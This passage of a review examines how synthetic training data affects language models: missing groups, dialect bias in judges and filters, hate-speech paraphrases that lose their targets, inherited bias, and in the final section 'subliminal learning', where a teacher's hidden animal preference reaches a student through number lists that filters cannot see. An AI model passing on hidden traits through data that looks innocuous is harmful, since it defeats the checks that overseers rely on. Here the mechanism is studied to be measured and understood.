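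### Missing countries and impossible marriages

The personas in these studies mostly came from real survey records. A developer who cannot use such records for privacy reasons might first generate a synthetic table of people, which can have its own gaps.

Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, made synthetic versions of a dataset from the 1990 US census. The original listed people from 40 countries of origin, but one of the first synthetic versions included only 31. Very few people in the original data came from the nine missing countries. This result came from a single early run with a generative adversarial network, not a language model. In such a system, one network generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers could restore rare cases by adjusting the process, but only because they already knew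 what to look for.

They also found combinations in the synthetic data that were rare or impossible in the original, which Johnson and Hajisharif had earlier named "intersectional hallucinations". The original data contained one person recorded as both female and a husband, while a synthetic version contained 259. Another 333 synthetic people were recorded as both single and a husband or wife. Widowed women who worked in technical support appeared in the original but not in the synthetic version. The synthetic version reproduced the combination of age, income and gender fairly well, so a table that is useless for one purpose could still be adequate for another.

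Checking every combination of columns soon becomes impractical. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, 455 sets of three and 1,365 sets of four. Lee and colleagues also argue that some errors are unavoidable, because a table that reproduced every combination exactly would be a copy and would not protect privacy. Someone has to decide which combinations matter, and a group that nobody considers is likely to be represented less accurately.

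Newer language models have a similar weakness with tables. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash summary statistics for patients with hip fractures. All three reproduced the patients' average age of about 86 but got many relations between variables wrong. The prompts had not included those relations, so the models had to guess them.

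### Training on simulated replies

Researchers at Stanford ran into the problem when training user simulators, models that predict how a particular person would reply to a post or a chatbot. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending about a month on synthetic data before giving up on it.

In one example, a Reddit post asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives. With a simple prompt, the model gave a balanced answer. With a better prompt, it took a side but gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the question or explained why Reddit had become so political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

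Wu and Khatua then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same method and computing power. During training, each model wrote replies to a post and received a higher reward the more closely its replies resembled the one in the dataset. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely changed on the real data.

To find out why, they used an open model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate how predictable each reply was. The synthetic replies, which GPT-4o-mini had written, were about as predictable to Qwen as Qwen's own replies. Real replies were less predictable on average, and their predictability ranged much more widely. Training on the synthetic replies therefore mostly reinforced what models already tend to write.

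The experiment is good evidence that progress on synthetic data can be misleading, but it does not show that real data produced a better simulator. The model trained on real replies barely improved either, and Wu and Khatua do not report how the model trained on synthetic data did on real replies. They limit their conclusion to their own case and suggest that more varied prompts, or starting with a small amount of real data, might work better.

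### Richer personas and real survey data

Defenders of simulated respondents can argue that a list of demographic facts tells a model very little about anyone, and adding more such facts does not seem to help. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models up to eight facts about each American respondent, including occupation, religion and ethnicity. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, these personas did not clearly improve overall accuracy compared with using no persona, and often reduced it. Accuracy changed little on most questions but fell sharply on a few questions and for some under-represented groups. Both models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, were small, so stronger ones may make better use of the details.

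Simulations built from people's own words work better. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe earlier research that built simulated people from interviews with 1,052 individuals. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* reports that, in a study of simulated participants, models reproduced people's answers about as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That is a sensible standard because people don't answer a survey in exactly the same way twice. But this method requires an interview with every person it simulates, so it extends human data rather than replacing it.

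Training on real answers also helps. The Stanford team later trained a simulator on real replies with a different kind of reward (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *HumanLM*). The simulator first describes the person's likely state of mind, such as sympathy for wildfire victims and anger at the government, and then writes the reply. A second model scores the description against the real reply, so the simulator is rewarded for the right attitude even if it uses different words.

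| | HumanLM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average match with real replies, out of 100 | 13.2 | 9.5 for the same model without this training |
| Participants who found the simulated reply mostly or almost the same as theirs | 55.9% | 45.0% for the best alternative |

HumanLM scored, on average, 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each of six datasets. The improvement is real, but a score of 13.2 is still low. The second row is based on 111 participants, so the difference is about 12 people.

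Fine-tuning on survey results is another option. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite a study in which training a model on countries' results in global surveys brought its answers closer to the real distributions, even for questions and countries not in the training data. Xie and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on data from a particular field makes generated data more realistic.

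Prompting and calibration have done less to make simulated people write like real ones. *MiroBench* compared simulated discussions with 4,292 real Reddit threads and found that better prompts helped only a little. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* found that a classifier could still tell social media posts by nine open models from posts by people after several kinds of adjustment.

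In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) say that better prompts and fine-tuning are useful for exploring ideas, but warn that neither comes with a formal statistical guarantee. A developer would still need real answers from each group to check the simulated ones. Survey percentages also leave out people's reasons, so a model can learn that 30% of a group opposes a policy and then write the same objection for all of them.

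## What happens when human training examples are replaced

Wu and Khatua compared a fully synthetic dataset with a fully real one, but developers can also mix the two. A substitution experiment tests such mixtures by replacing a growing share of the human training examples with generated ones and training a new student model at each step. The researcher keeps the total number of examples fixed, so that no student does better just by having more data, and evaluates every student on the same human-written test.

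### The last tenth

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, ran this experiment on eight English datasets. Four test whether a model can tell if a passage supports a claim, and four test whether it can answer questions about a passage, such as a fairy tale. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few human examples and had it write new claims or questions, with answers, for other passages. The models they trained were copies of Llama 3 8B.

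Replacing up to 90% of the human examples lowered the scores only slightly on all eight datasets. Replacing the last 10% lowered them much more, often by more than the first 90% had. Ashok and May then trained student models on 5,000 examples (500 for the smallest dataset) that were 95%, 97.5% or 100% synthetic. The models trained on 97.5% synthetic data reliably beat those trained on only synthetic data, so 125 human examples out of 5,000 were enough to make a difference. The pattern was the same with a different student model and with GPT-4 as the generator.

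Ashok and May could not tell from the students' mistakes why so few examples helped so much, but they found that the generated questions were longer than people's and that generated text copied more wording from the passage. The test questions came from the same datasets as the human training examples, so the students may mainly have learned from the 125 examples what those datasets' questions look like. If so, the examples would do little to teach them about rare customs. If 5% of the human examples were about a regional rite, a random 125 would include only about six of them.

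The conditions also favoured synthetic data. Every generated question started from an existing passage, so the experiment replaced the questions but not the source texts. GPT-3.5 may have seen most of the datasets during its training.

*What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) found harm at a much lower replacement rate. In its fixed-size experiments, which included an open-ended story completion task, replacing 10% of the human data raised the student's test loss. Loss rises when the student assigns a lower probability to the human-written answer, which can happen even when it answers as many questions correctly as before. This may explain part of the disagreement.

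### What one human example is worth

Ashok and May also estimated how much synthetic data it takes to match a little human data. They trained students on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to the scores:

y = a₀ + a₁ ln(x)

Here x is the number of synthetic examples, y is the score, and a₀ and a₁ are constants. They then added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score y\*, and calculated how many synthetic examples alone would reach it:

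x\* = exp((y\* − a₀) / a₁)

On WANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it would take more than 17,000 additional synthetic examples, or about 85 per human example. On FairyTaleQA, the formula gives about 200,000, or 1,000 per human example. Ashok and May advise against taking these numbers literally.

The exchange rate calls for caution partly because it depends on how much synthetic data the developer already has. Suppose a₁ is 2 points and 200 human examples raise the score by 3 points. To match that gain with synthetic data, the developer must multiply their existing synthetic examples by e^1.5, or about 4.5. A developer who has 1,000 needs about 3,500 more, or 17 per human example, while one who has 5,000 needs about 17,400 more, or 87 per human example.

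Whether human data is worth buying also depends on its price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human preference example costs about $1.30, roughly 130 times as much as a synthetic one. At those prices, the 85 synthetic examples from WANLI would be cheaper than one human example, but the 1,000 from FairyTaleQA would not. This comparison is rough because preference examples are a different kind of data. Discarded text can also raise the cost of synthetic data. For two grammar tasks, Lago and colleagues often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed.

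Banerjee and colleagues then compared the two kinds of preference data at equal cost instead of equal size. For $1,000, a developer could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to that amount, although most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data never caught up on summarising. On general helpfulness, it overtook synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three student models.

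When Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, the mixtures rarely beat the better source alone. In the summarization task, an automatic judge preferred the summaries of one student model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reference answers 52% to 56% of the time when it was trained on mixed data, compared with 72% for the best synthetic set and 59% for the best human set.

Some human data also performed poorly. Training on a dataset that inferred preferences from Reddit votes left student models worse than no training at all. But the judge in this study only chose the better answer overall. It agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable judge of ordinary helpfulness, but nobody checked how well the answers preserved anyone's culture.

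### Smaller languages

Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, replaced all the human training data in 11 languages. Four open models wrote 100 examples per category for three tasks: recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant, identifying a text's topic, and labelling its sentiment. They compared student models trained on these examples with student models trained on the same number of human ones.

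The results depended heavily on the prompt. The simplest prompt only described the category. The best one for the virtual assistant task added ten human examples in the target language, after which the generator checked its own output and discarded bad examples. These are the students' scores on that task, out of 100:

| Language | Human data | Synthetic, description only | Synthetic, best prompt |
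|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.3 | 92.4 | 93.0 |
| German | 94.4 | 88.1 | 92.6 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 71.9 | 80.4 |
| Welsh | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 87.7 |

The better prompt halved the average gap, to about 5 points, but the gap in Welsh was still 14 points. A developer who saw only the average would miss this.

Generating more text did not close the gap. In Azerbaijani and Welsh, the benefit of synthetic data levelled off after 50 to 60 examples per category, while scores generally kept rising with more human data. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the same 11 languages. Synthetic data was about as useful as human data up to roughly 100 examples in total. With 400, scores were higher with human data, by up to 10 points in low- and medium-resource languages and up to 5 in English and German.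 A special method for making the synthetic examples more varied might have helped, but the researchers did not use one.

Synthetic data was still useful in that study. Small student models trained on as few as 50 synthetic examples did better on average than the much larger model that produced the examples. For a language with only a few dozen labelled examples, this is a cheap way to build a working classifier.

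*Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (Kamath and Vajjala, 2025) tested how well models find the names of people, places and organisations in a text, a task closer to cultural markers. It covered 11 languages, including Igbo, Yoruba, Tamil and Danish. Training on even 100 human examples could give better results than training on thousands of synthetic ones. Further training on synthetic data could make a student model worse if it had already learned the task in a related language.

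GPT-4's examples were usually better training data than WikiANN, an existing, automatically labelled dataset, so they may be the best choice when no human data exists. But the researchers generated them with up to 500 prompts, each containing a new random sample of ten human examples. The synthetic set therefore probably drew on far more than 100 human examples, even though training on just 100 human examples could give better results.

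### Mixing ratios in pretraining

In pretraining, synthetic text replaces ordinary web pages, not carefully labelled examples. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* trained more than 1,000 models to look for good proportions of synthetic and web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text.

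The best share varied with the type of text:

| Synthetic text | Best share |
|---|---|
| Web pages in a clear, encyclopaedic style | About 30% |
| Web pages as questions and answers | About 50% for small models and datasets, falling towards 30% for larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Often under 5% for small models and datasets, rising for larger ones |

A best share of about 30% is consistent with Ashok and May's 90%, because they looked for the point where replacement starts to do serious damage, while this study looked for the mixture with the lowest loss. The study also used unfiltered web text, which leaves a lot of room for improvement through rewriting. The best share could well be higher with a different baseline or better synthetic text. A larger generator may not help, though, since rewrites by Llama 3 70B were no more useful than those by the 8B version.

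The study measured average loss on English text, so its ratios may not suit other languages. Words such as the Danish "hvor" (where) and the Turkish "dön" (turn), which appeared in the test text but were rare or absent in some training sets, had high losses. The synthetic sets had slightly narrower vocabularies than the web text. The mixture with the lowest average loss could therefore still be a poor choice for rare words.

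### What an average score hides

An overall score is an average weighted by each group's share of the test. If a group supplies 5% of the questions and the student's accuracy on them falls by 20 points, the overall score falls by one point:

0.05 × 20 = 1

As in the earlier wedding example, a small gain on the other questions could hide this loss. Even without that gain, the loss would be hard to notice, because a score of about 80% on a 1,000-question test has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way from chance alone.

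*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tested whether a good average score can hide this kind of weakness. The student models judged whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes when both sentences use the same words, which fails for "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor". Zhang and Pavlick expected synthetic data to make the models rely more on this shortcut, raising scores on a general test and lowering them on a test designed to catch it.

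That happened clearly in only one of six settings. With enough examples, synthetic data raised weak students' scores on the general test about as much as human data did. On the harder test, human data usually helped more or harmed less, though synthetic data did not consistently make students worse. The general test alone would not have revealed this difference. When the researchers selected synthetic examples that fitted the shortcut, accuracy on the hardest questions fell towards zero. Synthetic data can reinforce a shortcut, depending on how strongly the examples contain it.

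### Hate speech that turned polite

Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, evaluated hate speech classifiers trained on synthetic data and also read the generated text. They started with about 30,000 English posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, of which human annotators had rated 26% hateful. Three open models (Llama 2 Chat, Mistral and Mixtral) paraphrased every post, and each paraphrase kept the original's label. The researchers then trained the classifiers and tested them on other posts from the same dataset, tweets from a different one, and HateCheck, a set of examples designed to expose weaknesses.

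The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the hateful and non-hateful categories equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

| Training data | Same dataset | Other tweets | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Mixtral's paraphrases | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Mixtral's paraphrases, filtered | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |
| Human posts and Mixtral's paraphrases | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.619 |

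Replacement looks successful by these scores. Training on the paraphrases made the student somewhat less accurate on familiar data but much better on unfamiliar data, and adding them to the human posts improved some results and worsened none.

Two annotators then read 3,000 paraphrases, half of them from hateful posts. Almost half had changed category, mostly from hateful to harmless. A crude post telling queer feminists to stop became a request to "kindly halt this conduct". Some harmless posts became hateful when the paraphrase turned sarcasm into a serious statement.

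More than a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group the original was about. References to gender, race and sexuality disappeared most often, while those to religion and disability survived better. More than half of the posts that mentioned several identities, such as those about Black women, kept only one or none after paraphrasing. Casula and colleagues suspect that safety tuning taught the models to avoid hate against its most common targets. That is plausible, but Mistral and Mixtral, which had no official safeguards, behaved much like Llama.

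Slurs also disappeared from the words that best identified hateful posts. In Mixtral's paraphrases, words such as "woman", "individuals" and "homosexual" replaced them. A model trained on this text could learn to treat a mention of women or gay people as a sign of hate. It might also flag more posts overall, which could partly explain the higher scores on unfamiliar data, though the researchers did not test this.

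The filtered set shows most clearly how little a score can reveal about the training data. A classifier trained on the human posts removed every paraphrase that no longer seemed to fit its label. This left only 3% of Mixtral's texts labelled hateful, or fewer than 700, compared with nearly 8,000 human posts. Yet the student trained on this set scored 0.802 on the original dataset, almost the same as when trained on human data.

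The study covers only one language, two annotators and models from 2023, and newer models may be better at following a request to paraphrase. The annotators correctly identified whether a person or a model had written a text 88% of the time, but always guessing "model" would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the texts were by models.

Casula and colleagues did not report the students' scores by group. Casula and Tonelli, in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, reported group-level F1 scores for hate detection in a related experiment that kept 1,000 human posts and added about 30,000 synthetic ones.

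| Added to 1,000 human posts | Overall macro-F1 | Sexuality | Disability | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| Posts by Llama 3.1, given examples and a target group | 0.801 | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.589 |
| Posts by OPT-IML, fine-tuned without target groups | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.723 | 0.488 |
| Human posts with random word changes | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.799 | 0.601 |

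The two generators differ by half a point overall but by 10 points on religion. The religion scores varied a lot between repeated runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Swapping, inserting and deleting words in the human posts (last row) worked about as well as the best generated text, so generating text may not be worth the cost. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), which reports some of the same experiments, adds that annotators rated none of the texts behind the best generated-data score as realistic.

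Synthetic data can also reduce gaps between groups if the developer plans for them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaHate* that Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, scored 85.5% overall on one test, but 92.8% on hate against Christians and only 63.5% on hate against straight people. They then built a synthetic training set with balanced coverage of 34 groups. Training Llama 3.1 8B on it raised the model's average score on four other tests from 70.7% to 78.4%. When detectors handled a group badly, training on all 34 groups worked better than training on that group alone.

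### A substitution test for fidelity

None of these experiments measured cultural fidelity, and most used tasks with a short, fixed answer. A test of cultural fidelity could keep Ashok and May's design, which holds the number of training examples constant and varies the share that is synthetic, but it would need different questions and judges.

A study of replacement would first have to report results by group at every step. *Cyborg Data* (2025) did this for essay marking, replacing human marks with a model's in stages and checking how much average marks changed by gender, disability, income and whether a pupil was still learning English. Small groups need extra test questions to make such results precise enough to be useful. If a student model's accuracy on a group falls from 80% to 60%, the margin of error on that drop is about 17 points with 50 questions and about 6 with 400.

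The students would also have to write, since recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Researchers could ask each student for 50 accounts of a wedding in the region, then count how many mention the rite, how many versions of it appear and whose points of view they include.

Native speakers who know the practice would then judge the accounts without knowing which data each student was trained on. These raters should come from different villages, age groups and social positions, because one rater may call another village's version a mistake. The comparison must also include a student trained on native speakers' own writing, which the Javanese and Sundanese story experiment lacked. If the researchers keep some of that writing out of training, the raters can judge it alongside the students' accounts to show how high real accounts score.

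## How automatic selection and imitation pass on bias

Before training on synthetic text, developers usually score it with a judge model, filter out part of it, and mix the rest with other data. A student model then learns to imitate the result. Any of these steps can introduce a preference for one group's way of writing without anyone intending it.

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 dialogues, 500 of them (5%) in a minority dialect. The amount of that dialect in the student model's training data depends on how many of those 500 dialogues pass automatic selection.

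### How well automatic judges agree with people

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of generated training data for Indian languages with native speakers' ratings. Both rated a sample of 2,000 texts in Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi from 0 to 2 under the same instructions. Their ratings matched 96% to 98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45% to 60% on fluency and on whether a character in a dialogue stayed consistent.

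The high agreement on toxicity means little because the texts came from harmless prompts. Almost none were toxic, so a program that answered "not toxic" every time would have agreed with people about as often. The fluency figure matters more for selection. Native speakers gave top marks very consistently, so most of the disagreement probably came from GPT-4o marking down text that they accepted. If so, a developer who kept only what GPT-4o rated highly would throw away a lot of natural writing.

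*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports similar problems in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. LLM judges were fairly good at choosing the better of two answers but worse at scoring a single answer. Their rankings of whole models could still come close to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.76 in one case. Errors on single texts partly cancel out in such a ranking, so a judge can be good enough to compare models but still be poor at deciding which texts to keep.

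Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which scores each answer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in mainstream American English and African American English. On average, the models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately for the African American English texts. They often gave these texts lower scores, and they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English even when the user wrote in African American English.

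Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten had a measurable preference, but its direction changed with the task. On average, the mainstream version scored higher for problems about algorithms, and the African American English version scored higher for problems about planning. The differences were small, and a fixed bonus for the dialect could not correct them. Yang changed only the question, so the test doesn't show how these models would score an answer in the dialect, which is what matters when a judge selects training text.

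Suppose the judge passes 80% of the mainstream dialogues in the batch but only half of those in the dialect. Then 250 of the 7,850 dialogues that pass, or 3.2%, are in the dialect.

### What quality filters remove

Even a simple word filter can remove more text in one dialect than in another. The makers of C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The estimates depend on a program trained on tweets and census data to recognise these varieties.

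A filter that treated the batch in the same way would leave 145 dialogues in the dialect out of 7,274, or 2.0%. Each step multiplies the odds of finding the dialect in the data:

odds after = odds before × (share of the dialect kept ÷ share of the rest kept)

After both the judge and the filter, the ratio of dialect to other text is (500 ÷ 9,500) × (0.50 ÷ 0.80) × (0.58 ÷ 0.938) ≈ 0.020. Six milder steps, each keeping dialect text at 85% of the rate for other text, would reduce the ratio about as much as these two.

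Most newer filters show the same bias. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web documents and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. The researchers also estimated that African American English made up 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text. The share in FineWeb-Edu is 200 times smaller, but the two collections also differ in ways other than filtering.

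Some filters discard text that a language model predicts poorly, which puts dialects at a disadvantage regardless of content. Yang measured the prediction loss of nine base models on the same problems in standard English and African American English. The loss was about 0.56 higher per token in African American English. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the models typically gave each token in the dialect only about 57% as much probability (e^−0.56).

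Some of the filters in Deas and colleagues' test may have responded to length as well as dialect. The African American English documents were about a third shorter on average than the mainstream English ones, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifiers meant to recognise quality can pick up unrelated features such as length. Two of the three filters that did not favour mainstream English used Wikipedia as part of their standard of quality, which is surprising given the usual criticism of Wikipedia-based filters.

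Letting more text through does not guarantee better representation. Three annotators who speak African American English read samples that had survived C4's blocklist. Of the texts that contained features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these seemed machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The annotators found no features of the dialect in many samples, only lists of search terms or rappers' names, so the percentages above are probably too high. A student model trained on such text could learn a caricature of the dialect.

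Language detectors cause a different kind of loss. Chitale and colleagues filtered their data with a language detector and a limit on repeated words, which together removed less than 2% of most parts of the dataset but 17% of the translations from English. Assamese lost the most, because the generator often wrote Bengali, a similar language that shares its script. Removing the Bengali was correct, but it left even less data for Assamese, which had the least text to begin with. Ziems and colleagues note that language detection is unreliable for many minority dialects and low-resource languages, so it can also discard correct text.

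Developers may not notice when a filter removes cultural knowledge, because the same filter can raise test scores. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study in which keeping only English image captions improved a model's results on Western-centred tests but made it worse at understanding other cultures and at handling images from poorer groups.

An alternative to dropping unsuitable text is to rewrite it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) removed toxic language from a set of real posts this way, and the rewritten set was slightly more varied than the original and far more varied than conversations that a model wrote from scratch. But varied text can still fail to represent people, and the paraphrases that Casula and colleagues studied often left out the group the post was about.

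### Subject matter and the culture funnel

Developers usually add the selected text to a much larger mixture. If the developer adds 50,000 mathematics solutions to the batch, the 145 remaining dialogues in the dialect make up 0.25% of the total, even though no further filtering has removed any.

This kind of dilution helps to explain what Sahu and colleagues call the "culture funnel", the fall in cultural content from web text to the later training stages. To measure it, they used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets with the type of cultural content, the subject, the place described and, for items outside the pretraining data, the task.

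The tags agreed with the majority of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. On the cultural label, agreement with the majority ranged from 0.11 (close to chance) in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Tags of this quality can establish the drop from 65% of web documents to 12% of instruction prompts, but not the smaller difference between 12% of instruction prompts and 18% of the preference data.

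Mathematics makes up 42% of the instruction prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts, compared with less than 0.1% of the web documents. But the cultural share also falls within each subject:

| Subject | Web text | Instruction data | Preference data | Reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Social sciences | 87% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| General | 74% | 28% | 30% | 8% |
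| Mathematics | 18% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% |
| All subjects | 65% | 12% | 18% | 0.8% |

From these figures, the change in the mix of subjects accounts for roughly 14 to 30 points of the 53-point fall in the cultural share, depending on the order of the calculation. If the instruction data kept its own mix of subjects, but each subject was as cultural as it is on the web, about 35% of the prompts would be cultural. If it had the web's mix of subjects but kept its own rates within them, about 26% would be. Some of the remaining fall probably comes from comparing whole web documents with short prompts.

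The study therefore doesn't show how much culture disappears because a model wrote the text. The instruction data is only partly synthetic. In the preference dataset, AI supplied the ratings, but Sahu and colleagues tagged the prompts, which users wrote. Human origin doesn't guarantee cultural content either. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, only 24% of the prompts were cultural, presumably because people also ask chatbots for help with code and spreadsheets. The share was 50% in PRISM, which, like the Aya Dataset, came from a multilingual community of contributors. Measuring the effect of synthetic origin would require people and a model to write prompts on the same subjects for the same purposes.

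Adding languages brought in more places but did not raise the overall share of cultural text much. The 50 places that appeared most often in the cultural web text still included only one country in Africa and one in South America.

Sahu and colleagues gave a small multilingual model extra training on only the cultural items. Its score on a test of social norms rose by 0.2 points, but its mathematics score fell by 5. They then tried keeping all the data and attaching the tags to each example, so that the model could learn which places and customs each one was about. They report gains of 8 points on social norms and 6 on a test of stereotyping, though the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point. The two experiments started from different versions of the model, so the comparison is only approximate.

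### Learning the generator's mistakes

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student model trained on a teacher model's predictions can outperform one trained on the raw data, because the teacher has smoothed out random errors. But if the teacher has a persistent error, the student can inherit it no matter how much data it is trained on.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured stereotypes in models that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. On harmless prompts, these models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Toxic answers rose much less, from 17.7% to 20.3%, so a developer who checked only for toxicity would have missed most of the change. The comparison didn't include a model trained on human-written reasoning, so it can't show whether the teacher's biases or the training in reasoning caused the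 increase.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of biased text directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B write biographies of people in six professions, including nurses and software engineers, then trained the same model on a mix of these and real biographies. Generated biographies made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the 3,600 examples. Most prompts deliberately introduced a bias, for example by comparing two groups, while a neutral one gave no cue about gender.

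With every prompt and proportion, the trained model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was larger for men in nearly all cases. A shortage of women in the generated text can't explain this, because with the neutral prompt the model had written more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. The number of texts about a group therefore doesn't reliably predict what a student model will learn about it.

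The effects on culture depended on the task. Li and colleagues had the model answer opinion questions from the viewpoint of Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture, and mixed its answers with those of real people. With 10% or 20% generated answers, the model trained on the mix generally improved on tasks with little connection to cultural bias but got worse at tasks such as detecting misogyny and homophobia. In its stories, the share of negative adjectives rose for Arabic culture at the higher proportions of generated answers and fell for Spanish culture.

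A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result for gender. Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones, and the trained model recommended lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. They suspect that the tuning meant to make GPT-4o-mini fair had made it favor under-represented groups, and that the generated data then strengthened this bias. If so, a trained model can inherit a bias in either direction, and developers have to measure the direction for each generator.

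In both experiments, each model learned from its own output, so neither shows how well a bias passes to a different model. Most of the prompts also contained deliberate biases, so the results are better evidence of what biased text can do than of how biased ordinary synthetic data is.

Li and colleagues tried three remedies, and none worked everywhere:

| Remedy | Where it helped most |
|---|---|
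| A warning that the text may contain bias | Simple biases and classification tasks |
| Masking words such as "Arabic" | Small proportions of generated text |
| A penalty for differences between generated and real text | Broad decisions such as classification and salaries |

Masking would be a bad choice for cultural fidelity, since it hides which culture a text is about.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

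Judges and filters can only act on what they detect in the text. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that a student model can sometimes pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design by Cloud and colleagues and tests when it works.

Researchers instruct a model to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Sometimes the student now prefers wolves, although the lists contained only numbers.

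The result depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank, r, sets the size of these matrices, and α sets the strength of the change. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

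The transfer also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The default one for Qwen, the model in most of these experiments, says that it is Qwen. Before training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf. These are the figures after training:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
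| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen | None | 11.4% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0% | 95.7% | 17.9% |

The effect could be very strong, but it mostly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, and it also disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen it appeared for wolves, cats and eagles but not for dolphins. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way for traits to pass between models.

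Other experiments suggest that hidden transfer can occur between model families. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) trained models from other families on data generated by a Qwen model with an added preference for certain animals or plants. Some of the preferences transferred, but more weakly and less reliably than within one family. Data from a Qwen model without an added preference also changed these models' answers substantially, so tests need to subtract this background effect.

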